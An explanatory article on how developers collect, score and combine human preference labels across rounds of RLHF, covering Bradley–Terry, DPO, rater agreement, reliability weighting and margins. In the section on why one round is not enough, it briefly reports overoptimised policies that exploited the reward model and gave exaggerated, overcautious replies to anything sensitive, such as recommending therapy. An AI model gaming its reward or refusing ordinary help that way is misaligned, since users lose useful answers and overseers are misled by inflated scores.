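# Combining human preference labels from successive rounds of AI training

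## How preference labels are collected and used in rounds

A preference label records that a person compared two answers to the same prompt and judged one of them better. Developers train language models on these labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and large developers usually repeat it in rounds. In each round, they collect labels on the current model's answers and then retrain the model. After some months, a project has labels from many people, made at different times, on the answers of several models, and the developers have to decide how to combine them.

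### One round, step by step

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of the cycle, describing how Meta ran it for its Llama 2 chat model. A rater, the person who compares answers, writes a prompt. Two variants of the policy, the language model in training, each answer it, using different amounts of randomness in sampling so that the answers differ. The rater picks the better answer and marks how much better it is on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

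Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a copy of the chat model with a new output layer that gives any prompt and answer a single numerical score. A reward model can score far more answers than raters could read, and developers use the scores to retrain the policy. In rejection sampling, the policy produces several answers to each prompt and developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers update the policy slightly after each small batch of answers, so each update uses its latest output. Meta used rejection sampling alone for the earlier versions of the chat model and added PPO later. The new policy then produces the answers for the next set of comparisons.

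Other developers collect labels differently, and some of the differences affect how useful the labels are. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters hold open-ended conversations. At each turn the rater chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four labels, which are not independent because they share a rater, a topic and a history of earlier choices. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their raters, they also found that roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80 per cent of the data.

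### Turning choices into scores

A label gives only the winner. To get from winners to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

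If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will prefer each one 50 per cent of the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 points raises this to 88 per cent. This is a strong assumption. If raters prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding the same number to both leaves the predicted percentage unchanged. A score of 3 from one round's reward model and a score of 3 from the next round's therefore do not necessarily mean the same thing.

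Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the scores differ by 1 in favour of A. A rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31, and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. The label for B also changes the scores more, because the size of its gradient is 0.73 against 0.27 for A. Each of these is the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. If ten raters judge the same pair and seven pick A, the total loss is lowest when the formula predicts a 70 per cent chance of A, at a score difference of ln(7/3) = 0.85. If all ten pick A, or if there is only one label, no finite difference is best, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. When each pair comes from one rater's own live conversation, it normally has only one label, so only similar pairs on which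 other raters chose differently can keep the score difference moderate.

Bai and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with raters' actual choices on held-out labels. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels was very well calibrated. When it predicted a 73 per cent chance that raters would prefer an answer, they preferred it about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident. These results are decent evidence that the formula describes the average over a pool of raters, but little evidence that it describes any one of them. Calibration was also worse at high scores, where a well-trained policy's answers lie.

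Developers also disagree on how to use the strength of a preference. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that a "significantly better" answer had to outscore the rejected one by more. This raised accuracy on their helpfulness test set only slightly, from 62.5 per cent without a margin to 63.0 per cent with a small one, and tripling the margins gave 62.9 per cent.

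The Bradley–Terry formula can also be used in reverse, to simulate raters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two answers, the formula converts the scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability picks the preferred answer. The experimenters chose a large model so that the simulated choices would be complex enough to resemble human ones. But such a rater follows Bradley–Terry exactly and applies the same standard to all 200,000 training prompts. Experiments with these raters cannot show how a method handles people who disagree or whose standards change, unless the experimenters build both into the simulator.

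### The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

A reward model's scores deserve trust only for answers that resemble those in its training data. Developers therefore often hold the policy near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the score:

total reward = score − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting one. With β = 0.01 and a divergence of 20, the penalty lowers the score by 0.2 points.

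The penalty can be very small. Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and found that the penalty helped stabilize training and keep the policy from exploiting the reward model. Bai and colleagues used 0.001. Because their divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

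Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given scores, the policy that earns the highest total reward is known exactly: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn this around, and the score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made it, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two scores, so Bradley–Terry becomes a statement about the policy alone:

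P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])))

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. Training changes π directly to minimise the same loss as before, −ln P(chosen over rejected). Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6. The difference between these changes is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1, so the implied preference is again 73 per cent.

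DPO is simpler to run than training with a reward model, but plain DPO trains only on a fixed set of answer pairs that raters have compared. If an older policy wrote those answers, the current policy's own answers play no part in training until someone collects new pairs. A reward model can score whatever answers the current policy produces.

### Why one round is not enough

Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that its score rises while its real quality falls. Bai and colleagues saw this early in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, which scored well on harmlessness but was of little use. For example, the policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

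They also looked for it more systematically by splitting their labels in half and training one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did. Such a gap shows that the first model's score overstates the improvement, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse. The test may also miss cases, because reward models trained on halves of the same dataset can make the same mistakes.

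Later rounds need new labels because training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, and the first round contains few labels for these, since the first policy seldom wrote them. The policy can move far from where it started. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in score grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on a new policy's answers if it hasn't been trained on similar ones, so they gathered fresh comparisons before each new version.

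The best direct test in this early work is also from Bai and colleagues. They trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their original model. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from a model improved by rejection sampling, and 15,000 from policies that they had retrained roughly weekly. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset, so the benefit of rounds does not come only from having more labels. However, the mixed data was both more varied and more recent, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The pool of raters had also changed, and Bai and colleagues thought that its quality had probably improved. If so, some of the advantage came from better raters and would have appeared without any retraining.

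Later rounds also bring harder comparisons. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74 per cent of the time on answers from the original model, 70 per cent on those from rejection sampling, and 67 per cent on those from the retrained policies. At Meta, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Close pairs carry much less information. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice in 80.7 per cent of the clearest pairs but only 54.7 per cent of the closest ones, where chance would give 50 per cent. So the labels nearest to the current policy, which are the most relevant to it, are also the noisiest.

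### From the first experiments to Llama 3

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, traces the method to Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose agents learned games and simulated robot tasks from human comparisons, and to Stiennon and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, who applied it to text summaries and released about 179,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues adopted the method of Stiennon and colleagues. For about five weeks, they updated the reward model and the policy roughly every week and sent the new policies to the raters. They kept several versions in use at once, partly because this kind of training makes a policy's answers more alike, and a single version would have given raters less varied pairs.

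Meta did the same on a much larger scale. For Llama 2 it collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. People use the word "round" loosely, and labels may arrive far more often than new policies do. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more raters and the raters got faster. The last three batches make up 45 per cent of the total and the first seven only 20 per cent. A developer who gives every comparison equal weight therefore favours the latest weeks heavily, perhaps without meaning to. Meta also asked its raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and the average answer grew from about 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259.

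By 2024 repeated rounds had become the norm. Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, four for Nvidia's Nemotron and six for Llama 3.1, and said nobody knew whether there was a ceiling. It estimated from the Llama 2 figures and rumours that Meta had spent 10 to 20 million dollars or more on preference data. It said the rounds were mostly for practical reasons, because data companies deliver labels in instalments and a small training run shows early whether a project is on track.

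Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches of labels for six weeks. The first weeks are largely spent on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Early labels may therefore be less useful for two unrelated reasons. They concern the answers of a weaker policy, and they were collected while the raters and buyer were still working out the task.

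### What is known of current practice

Much of the detail above dates from 2022 and 2023 because companies have since disclosed far less. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and graded what each disclosed on ten points, such as the choice of raters, the number of labels and their use in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published detailed accounts of early models but less, or nothing, about later ones. The 2025 documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the companies used human-collected data, or whether they used any. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also considers others, including that the companies had shifted their attention to reasoning and new capabilities and may have had little new to report about human feedback. His survey ends in September 2025, so it does not cover the past year's models.

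Even the more open papers tend to omit the information most useful for combining labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Open data are also scarce. Of the companies in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic had published preference labels from work on its model family, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them; the largest recent public sets of human preferences are Nvidia's HelpSteer collections. Many newcomers use judgements written by a model instead of human labels.

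Such model-written feedback has replaced part of the raters' work, and so has automatic checking. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of model-written feedback, people write down principles and a language model applies them. With automatic checking, a program can pair a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one without a rater looking at either. This also works for instructions with a checkable condition. Lambert's example is a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A model is asked for the poem once with the condition and once without it, and the poem written with the condition becomes the chosen answer.

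It is hard to say how far the substitutes have displaced people. Chalkidis reports that most of the data for training Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) came from models. But that data includes example answers as well as preferences, and according to Interconnects, preferences were the only part of the new recipe that still came from humans in 2024. Lambert writes that the balance between human and model-written preferences is unknown for the latest models. Automatic checks suit mathematics, code and formal constraints, but not tone, tact or the usefulness of advice, which still require judgement.

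### Raters, rounds and change

Suppose ten raters compare two answers in March and split seven to three. In June, they compare two answers from a later policy and split five to five. A developer with both results faces three problems that are easy to confuse.

Developers have to decide separately how to combine labels from different raters and how to combine labels from different rounds. If seven of ten raters prefer the first answer in a pair, the developer could train on that as a plain win for the first answer or as a soft label of 70 per cent. The three dissenters might be careless, or they might want something different from an assistant. If the pair was labelled in March, the developer also has to decide whether it still belongs in the training set in June, when the model no longer writes answers like those, and if so, how much it should count.

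The third problem is what to do when something has changed between March and June. The even split could come from distribution shift, a change in the material, because a better policy writes answers that are harder to tell apart. It could equally come from rater drift, a change in how people judge the same material, because the raters or instructions are new or the same people have come to expect more. More ordinary June labels can't show which happened, because each one pairs June's raters with June's answers. To find out, June's raters have to judge the March pairs.

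## Turning several ratings of one pair into a training label

Suppose three raters compare the same two answers, and two prefer A while one prefers B. Before training, the developer has to turn these judgements into one or more labels. The table lists the usual options and what each would add to the training set for this pair.

| Method | What enters the training set |
|---|---|
| One rater per pair | A wins or B wins, depending on which rater saw the pair |
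| Majority vote | A wins |
| Unanimous pairs only | Nothing |
| Every rating kept | Three labels: A wins twice, B wins once |
| Soft label | One label: A, 67 per cent |
| Reliability-weighted vote | A wins or B wins, depending on how reliable the dissenter is |

Keeping every rating and using a soft label have nearly the same effect. With a soft label, the training loss becomes

loss = −q × ln P(A over B) − (1 − q) × ln P(B over A)

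where q is the share of raters who chose A. For a two-to-one split this is lowest at a score difference of ln 2 = 0.69, and three separate labels lead to the same difference. They only give the pair three times the weight of a pair with one label. Majority vote removes every sign of dissent, so a two-to-one pair pushes the scores apart just as hard as a three-to-nil pair.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ widely in how many raters they use and how they combine the judgements, and they often explain these choices only partly or not at all in their technical reports.

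### What a fixed budget buys

The money spent on another rating of an old pair could instead buy a rating of a new one. Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 ratings, one answer in each pair is better, and each rater independently picks that answer 70 per cent of the time.

| Use of 3,000 ratings | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 70% |
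| Majority of three | 1,000 | 784 | 216 | 78.4% |
| Unanimous threes only | about 370 | 343 | 27 | 92.7% |

If three raters judge each pair independently and each is right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority label is therefore correct with probability 0.784. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the raters are unanimous on 37 per cent of pairs, and about 93 per cent of those labels (0.343/0.370) are correct.

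Majority voting looks like poor value here, since it triples the cost of each pair to gain 8.4 points of accuracy. The whole gain comes from the unanimous pairs. On the 630 pairs that split two to one, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time (0.441/0.630), exactly as often as a single rater, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A soft label records that the split pairs are less certain, but it overstates the certainty of the unanimous pairs, giving them 100 per cent when the correct figure is 93.

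Random labelling errors shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, but they don't reverse them. If 70 per cent of labels favour the better answer, the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.85. If 92.7 per cent do, it is lowest at 2.54. Errors that raters share are worse. If all three raters favour the longer answer whatever it says, they will be unanimous, and adding more votes from raters like them won't reveal the problem. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, so the developer has paid for three ratings and got the accuracy of one.

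A unanimity rule also removes a larger share of close pairs than of clear ones. If half the pairs are clear, with raters right 95 per cent of the time, and half are close, with raters right 55 per cent of the time, three raters will agree on 86 per cent of the clear pairs but only 26 per cent of the close ones. Clear pairs will then make up 77 per cent of the pairs that remain. Pairs tend to get closer as the policy improves, so the rule removes a larger share of each later round. A developer who filters first and then pools the rounds therefore gives the older ones extra weight, perhaps without noticing.

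Some experiments show how reward models respond to noisier or cleaner labels, though none settles how to spend a budget for human raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used 40,000 simulated labels and varied the share of wrong ones from 5 to 38 per cent. Bradley–Terry reward models did better than models built as ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. With only 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. This is good evidence against buying more pairs without curating them, but weaker evidence about whether to hire a second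 and third rater, because people handled only a couple of per cent of the final pairs and the curation involved much more than counting votes.

### How often raters agree

The 70 per cent in the budget is an assumption. Developers usually have no answer key to check raters against, so they measure how often two raters agree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two early figures. Raters who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time.

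These rates are easy to misread as accuracy. If two raters are each right with probability p, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who are right 70 per cent of the time would agree on only 58 per cent of pairs. By the same calculation, 72.6 per cent agreement implies that each rater is right about 84 per cent of the time. One such rater is more accurate than a majority vote of three raters from the budget example. The conversion is rough because it treats every pair as equally hard, and it is invalid if raters share their mistakes.

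Newer figures for long, open-ended answers are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts to a pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. Papers often express such results as kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

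kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options and chance agreement of 50 per cent, 71.4 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35).

Other tasks give very different agreement rates. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters chose among four possible labels. All three matched on 39.2 per cent of samples, two matched on 52.5 per cent, and none matched on 8.3 per cent. On average, any two raters agreed about 57 per cent of the time. Guessing evenly among four labels would give 25 per cent, so this rate can't be compared directly with one from a two-option task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters followed a protocol with four fixed dimensions and gave identical labels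 on 70 of 100 items, for a kappa of 0.71. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the raters, because raters have less to disagree about when the instructions define most of what counts as better.

A reward model that always picked the answer most experts would choose could match a single expert more often than two experts match each other. Under the same rough assumptions as before, it would match one about 83 per cent of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* describes its agreement rate of 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound, and other researchers sometimes also treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a reward model could reach, but a model that has reached it may still be able to improve a good deal.

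### Weighting raters by reliability

Some raters are more careful than others, and a vote can allow for this. If one answer is right and raters err independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds the weights of the raters who chose A and subtracts the weights of those who chose B. If both answers were equally likely to be better before anyone rated them, the result is the log odds that A is better.

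A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the 90 per cent rater chooses A and two 60 per cent raters choose B, the total is 1.39 in favour of A. This corresponds to odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent probability that A is better, even though B got more votes. The developer can record a win for A or use the 80 per cent as a soft label. It would take six 60 per cent raters to outweigh the 90 per cent one. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts in favour of the other answer.

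With three raters per pair, weights change the result only when one rater outweighs the other two combined, which takes a large difference in skill. A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.39, less than the combined weight of 1.69 for two raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time.

The formula needs a value of p for each rater. A developer can get one by mixing in test pairs with agreed answers, if suitable pairs exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring each rater's consistency instead, for example by checking whether they make the same choice at another time, when the question is framed differently, or when the answers are in the opposite order. The rater's contribution to the reward model's loss is then multiplied by the resulting score. A rater with unusual but consistent views keeps full weight, as does one who always picks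 the longer answer.

### The Dawid–Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. The problem came from medicine, where observers make errors when compiling patient records and the true facts may be unavailable.

The method gives each rater an error table, also called a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each response for each possible right answer. Take a rater who picks the left-hand answer 95 per cent of the time when it is better, but picks the right-hand answer only 65 per cent of the time when that one is better. The table shows a habit of favouring the left, which a single accuracy figure of 80 per cent would hide. The procedure then runs as follows:

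1. Guess the right answer for every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and work out each rater's error table and how often each answer is right overall.
3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each answer for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that answer k is right is proportional to

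(overall frequency of k) × (probability of rater 1's response if k is right) × (probability of rater 2's response if k is right) × …

and the developer rescales the results to add up to one. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene described it as slow but sure.

The method can overturn a majority. For example, suppose raters X, Y and Z judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 60. Z disagrees with the other two on 25 pairs, Y on 10 and X on 5. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that both answers in a pair are equally likely to be better and that each rater's error rate is the same whichever one is better.

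X agrees with the majority on 95 pairs, Y on 90 and Z on 75, which gives them weights of 2.94, 2.20 and 1.10. On the five pairs where X stands alone, Y and Z have a combined weight of 3.30 against X's 2.94, so the majority has only a 59 per cent chance of being right. X therefore gets partial credit for those five pairs, while Y and Z lose some. The estimated accuracies become 95.2, 88.8 and 71.9 per cent. On the next pass, the majority's chance of being right on the five pairs falls to 51 per cent, and on the pass after that to 47. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at 98 per cent for X, 86 for Y and 71 for Z, with a 79 per cent chance that X is right on the five pairs.

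X rose because X and Y agree on 85 pairs, while X and Z agree on 70 and Y and Z on 65. The correction is good if X and Y agree because both are accurate, but they might instead both like confident, neatly formatted answers while only Z checks the facts. The method can't distinguish these cases. It assumes that one answer really is better and that raters' errors are independent given which one it is. Both assumptions fail when people disagree because they want different things.

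The method also needs raters who judge some of the same pairs, so that their ratings can be compared. If there are only two raters, their agreement rate alone can't show which of them is better. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two raters, both language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. The method often can't be used on public preference data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the PRISM dataset has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and that HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. MultiPref is a rare exception, with two crowdworkers and two experts rating each of its 10,461 pairs.

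How much the Dawid–Skene method helps with preference labels is uncertain. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with simpler votes at recovering the true category of a shop product. It was six to seven points more accurate than majority voting in a test that included adversarial raters, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate without them. With three raters, a vote weighted by a single reliability score exactly matched majority voting. The Dawid–Skene lead over majority voting grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, a lopsided pattern that an error table captures. The gain may well be smaller for preference labels, because a shop product has a correct category and a preference may not. Showing the two answers in random order also leaves less room for lopsided errors,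 apart from a bias toward one side of the screen.

### Meta's comparison of three kinds of label

Meta has tested some of these choices on preference labels. Its March 2026 account of the social chat models it built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger includes a controlled comparison. Three raters independently judged each pair in a set taken from user traffic, and Meta built three training sets from their ratings. The first held only the unanimous pairs. The second kept every rating, including those that contradicted each other. The third held each pair once, with the label of one rater picked at random.

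On each set, Meta trained a pointwise reward model, which scores each answer separately, and a pairwise reward model, which takes both answers as input. Meta then measured how often the models predicted the raters' choice on two test sets. One was labelled with a single random rating per pair, and the other contained only pairs on which the raters were unanimous.

| Training labels | Pointwise, random-rating test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, random-rating test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
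|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | 59.01% | 66.84% | 59.10% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02% | 70.86% | 60.60% | 72.87% |
| Every rating kept | 58.94% | 70.59% | 61.50% | 72.08% |
| One random rating | 60.18% | 70.96% | 60.70% | 72.50% |

On the unanimous test set, training raised accuracy by about 4 points for the pointwise model and 5 to 6 for the pairwise one. The choice of training labels changed accuracy by less than 1 point, and no method was best throughout. Training on one random rating per pair worked about as well as training on all three, and would have cost a third as much in ratings. The comparison may understate the value of single ratings, because Meta did not spend the savings on new pairs, as a developer with a fixed budget could.

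The choice of test labels mattered far more. The pointwise models barely improved on the random-rating test set, and a developer who had only that test might have concluded that the new data were useless. Dilution could explain much of why the improvement looked so small. If unanimous pairs make up 40 per cent of a test set and training helps only on those, a 4-point gain on them raises the overall score by only 1.6 points. For this task, Meta's results support buying one rating per pair for training and several per pair for testing.

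Meta did not test majority votes, soft labels or reliability weights. It compared only the reward models, so the results don't show whether policies trained with them would have differed. The raters were judging how engaging an answer was, which is largely a matter of taste, and Meta cautioned that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

### Strength ratings and margins

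A single rater can also express doubt by marking one answer "slightly better" instead of "significantly better". This is much cheaper than asking two more people, although raters may differ on how large a difference counts as "significant".

In the loss that Meta used for Llama 2, the margin m depends on this rating:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)))]

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 (the same as for two equal scores without a margin), and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Meta's smaller set of margins was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 and 1/3 for the two ratings below it, and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. Its larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy rose slightly on average, but the gain was uneven.

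| Rater's judgement | No margin | Smaller margins | Larger margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

Larger margins slightly improved results on the clearest pairs and slightly worsened them on the closest ones. They also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and Meta noted that PPO can be sensitive to such a change. Once training includes a margin, the difference between two answers' scores no longer translates directly into the share of raters who would choose one over the other. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as data grew.

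Wang and colleagues estimated preference strength when nobody had recorded it. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's 2022 labels, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the ten score differences for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models tended to favour the answer the rater had rejected, even after training on that label. The researchers used these averages as margins and reversed the labels with the lowest values. Both steps improved the reward model. The researchers also softened labels by a fixed amount, which is called label smoothing. If a developer enters every win as 90 per cent, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 2.20, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit.

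Reversing labels is the riskiest of these steps. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a separate validation set, it agreed with the original label on only 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, which suggests that many of these labels are mistakes. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, and a rater with an uncommon but sincere standard would look just like a careless one.

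### Whether to keep near-ties

Many developers, like Bai and colleagues, discard pairs that raters could hardly tell apart. For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs in which the rater had marked the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better". This can remove a lot of data. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn from preference strength, ignored ties in both training and testing, and they made up 26.32 per cent of ratings in a version of MultiPref with the longest texts removed. Like a unanimity rule, the Llama 3 filter will tend to remove more from later rounds.

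Wang and colleagues' experiments support discarding. They sorted the training pairs by estimated strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest two groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two, where the average difference was near zero, were right about half the time. Models trained on the stronger groups all learned something useful, but the strongest group did not produce the best model, because the model quickly picked up superficial patterns in it. Softer labels reduced that problem.

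In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Kuaishou filtered pairs with GPT-4 before any person saw them. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they dropped pairs with equal scores and pairs with extreme gaps, such as 5 against 1, which they thought a reward model could already tell apart. Raters then reviewed the remaining pairs, about 54,000, and kept about 30,000. Compared with GPT-4 filtering alone, adding the human review raised average accuracy on public test sets from 67.5 to 68.3 per cent for a smaller reward model and from 70.4 to 71.4 per cent for a larger one.

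Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that near-ties can still be useful for training. They first confirmed that DPO does worse on near-ties by training on three sets of 5,000 pairs, where results declined steadily from the clearest set to the closest. This is probably because two similar answers share much of their wording, so DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. The researchers therefore used DPO for the clearer pairs, then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers for the 7,387 closest pairs.

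For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 9.37 to 14.42 per cent after correcting for answer length. The new method also beat discarding the close pairs on that measure. But on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, it scored 16.6 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for plain DPO. The gain also depended on treating only the closest pairs this way. When Pang and colleagues tripled the cut-off, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.80 per cent, well below plain DPO.

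These results support near-tie labels less than they first appear to. Fine-tuning on the chosen answer uses it as a good example to imitate and ignores the fact that it beat the other one. If the two answers are about equally good, the rejected one might have worked almost as well. The margins also came from language models' scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a human rater hesitates. Developers who drop close pairs from reward model training could still keep the better answers for fine-tuning.

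A model can also predict a small margin for a pair that nobody has labelled yet. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labelling budget is better spent on these pairs, and that spending more of it in the earlier rounds helps. If a person can easily choose between two answers that the model can't separate, the label is very useful. However, the raters in this experiment were simulated, and every label cost the same. People find some pairs harder than others, and when both they and the model are unsure, the developer may pay extra for a label that is only a guess.

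## Deciding what rater disagreement means and how to keep it

When three raters split two to one, the record looks the same whether one misread an answer or all three read carefully and wanted different things. More votes can outweigh a misreading, but if 30 per cent of users want shorter answers, more votes will only show that split more clearly. A developer therefore needs some idea of why raters differ before choosing how to combine their ratings.

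### Five causes and their signs

| Cause | What points to it | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | The choice conflicts with something anyone can check, or the rater reverses it on a second reading | More votes, or less weight for careless raters |
| Unclear instructions | Each rater is consistent, but they explain "better" differently, and the split shrinks when they judge accuracy, detail and tone separately | Clearer instructions |
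| An ambiguous prompt | Each answer fits a different reading of the prompt, and the split shrinks when someone adds the missing detail | A clearer prompt, or a model that asks |
| Different tastes or values | The same people take the same side on many similar pairs, and keep to it when they see a pair again | A method that keeps the disagreement |
| No settled preference | The same rater's choice changes with the time, the wording or the order of the answers | Dropping the label or giving it less weight |

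None of these signs are visible when each pair has only one rating. To tell the causes of disagreement apart, a developer needs several raters per pair, a record of who gave each rating, and some pairs that the same rater rates twice.

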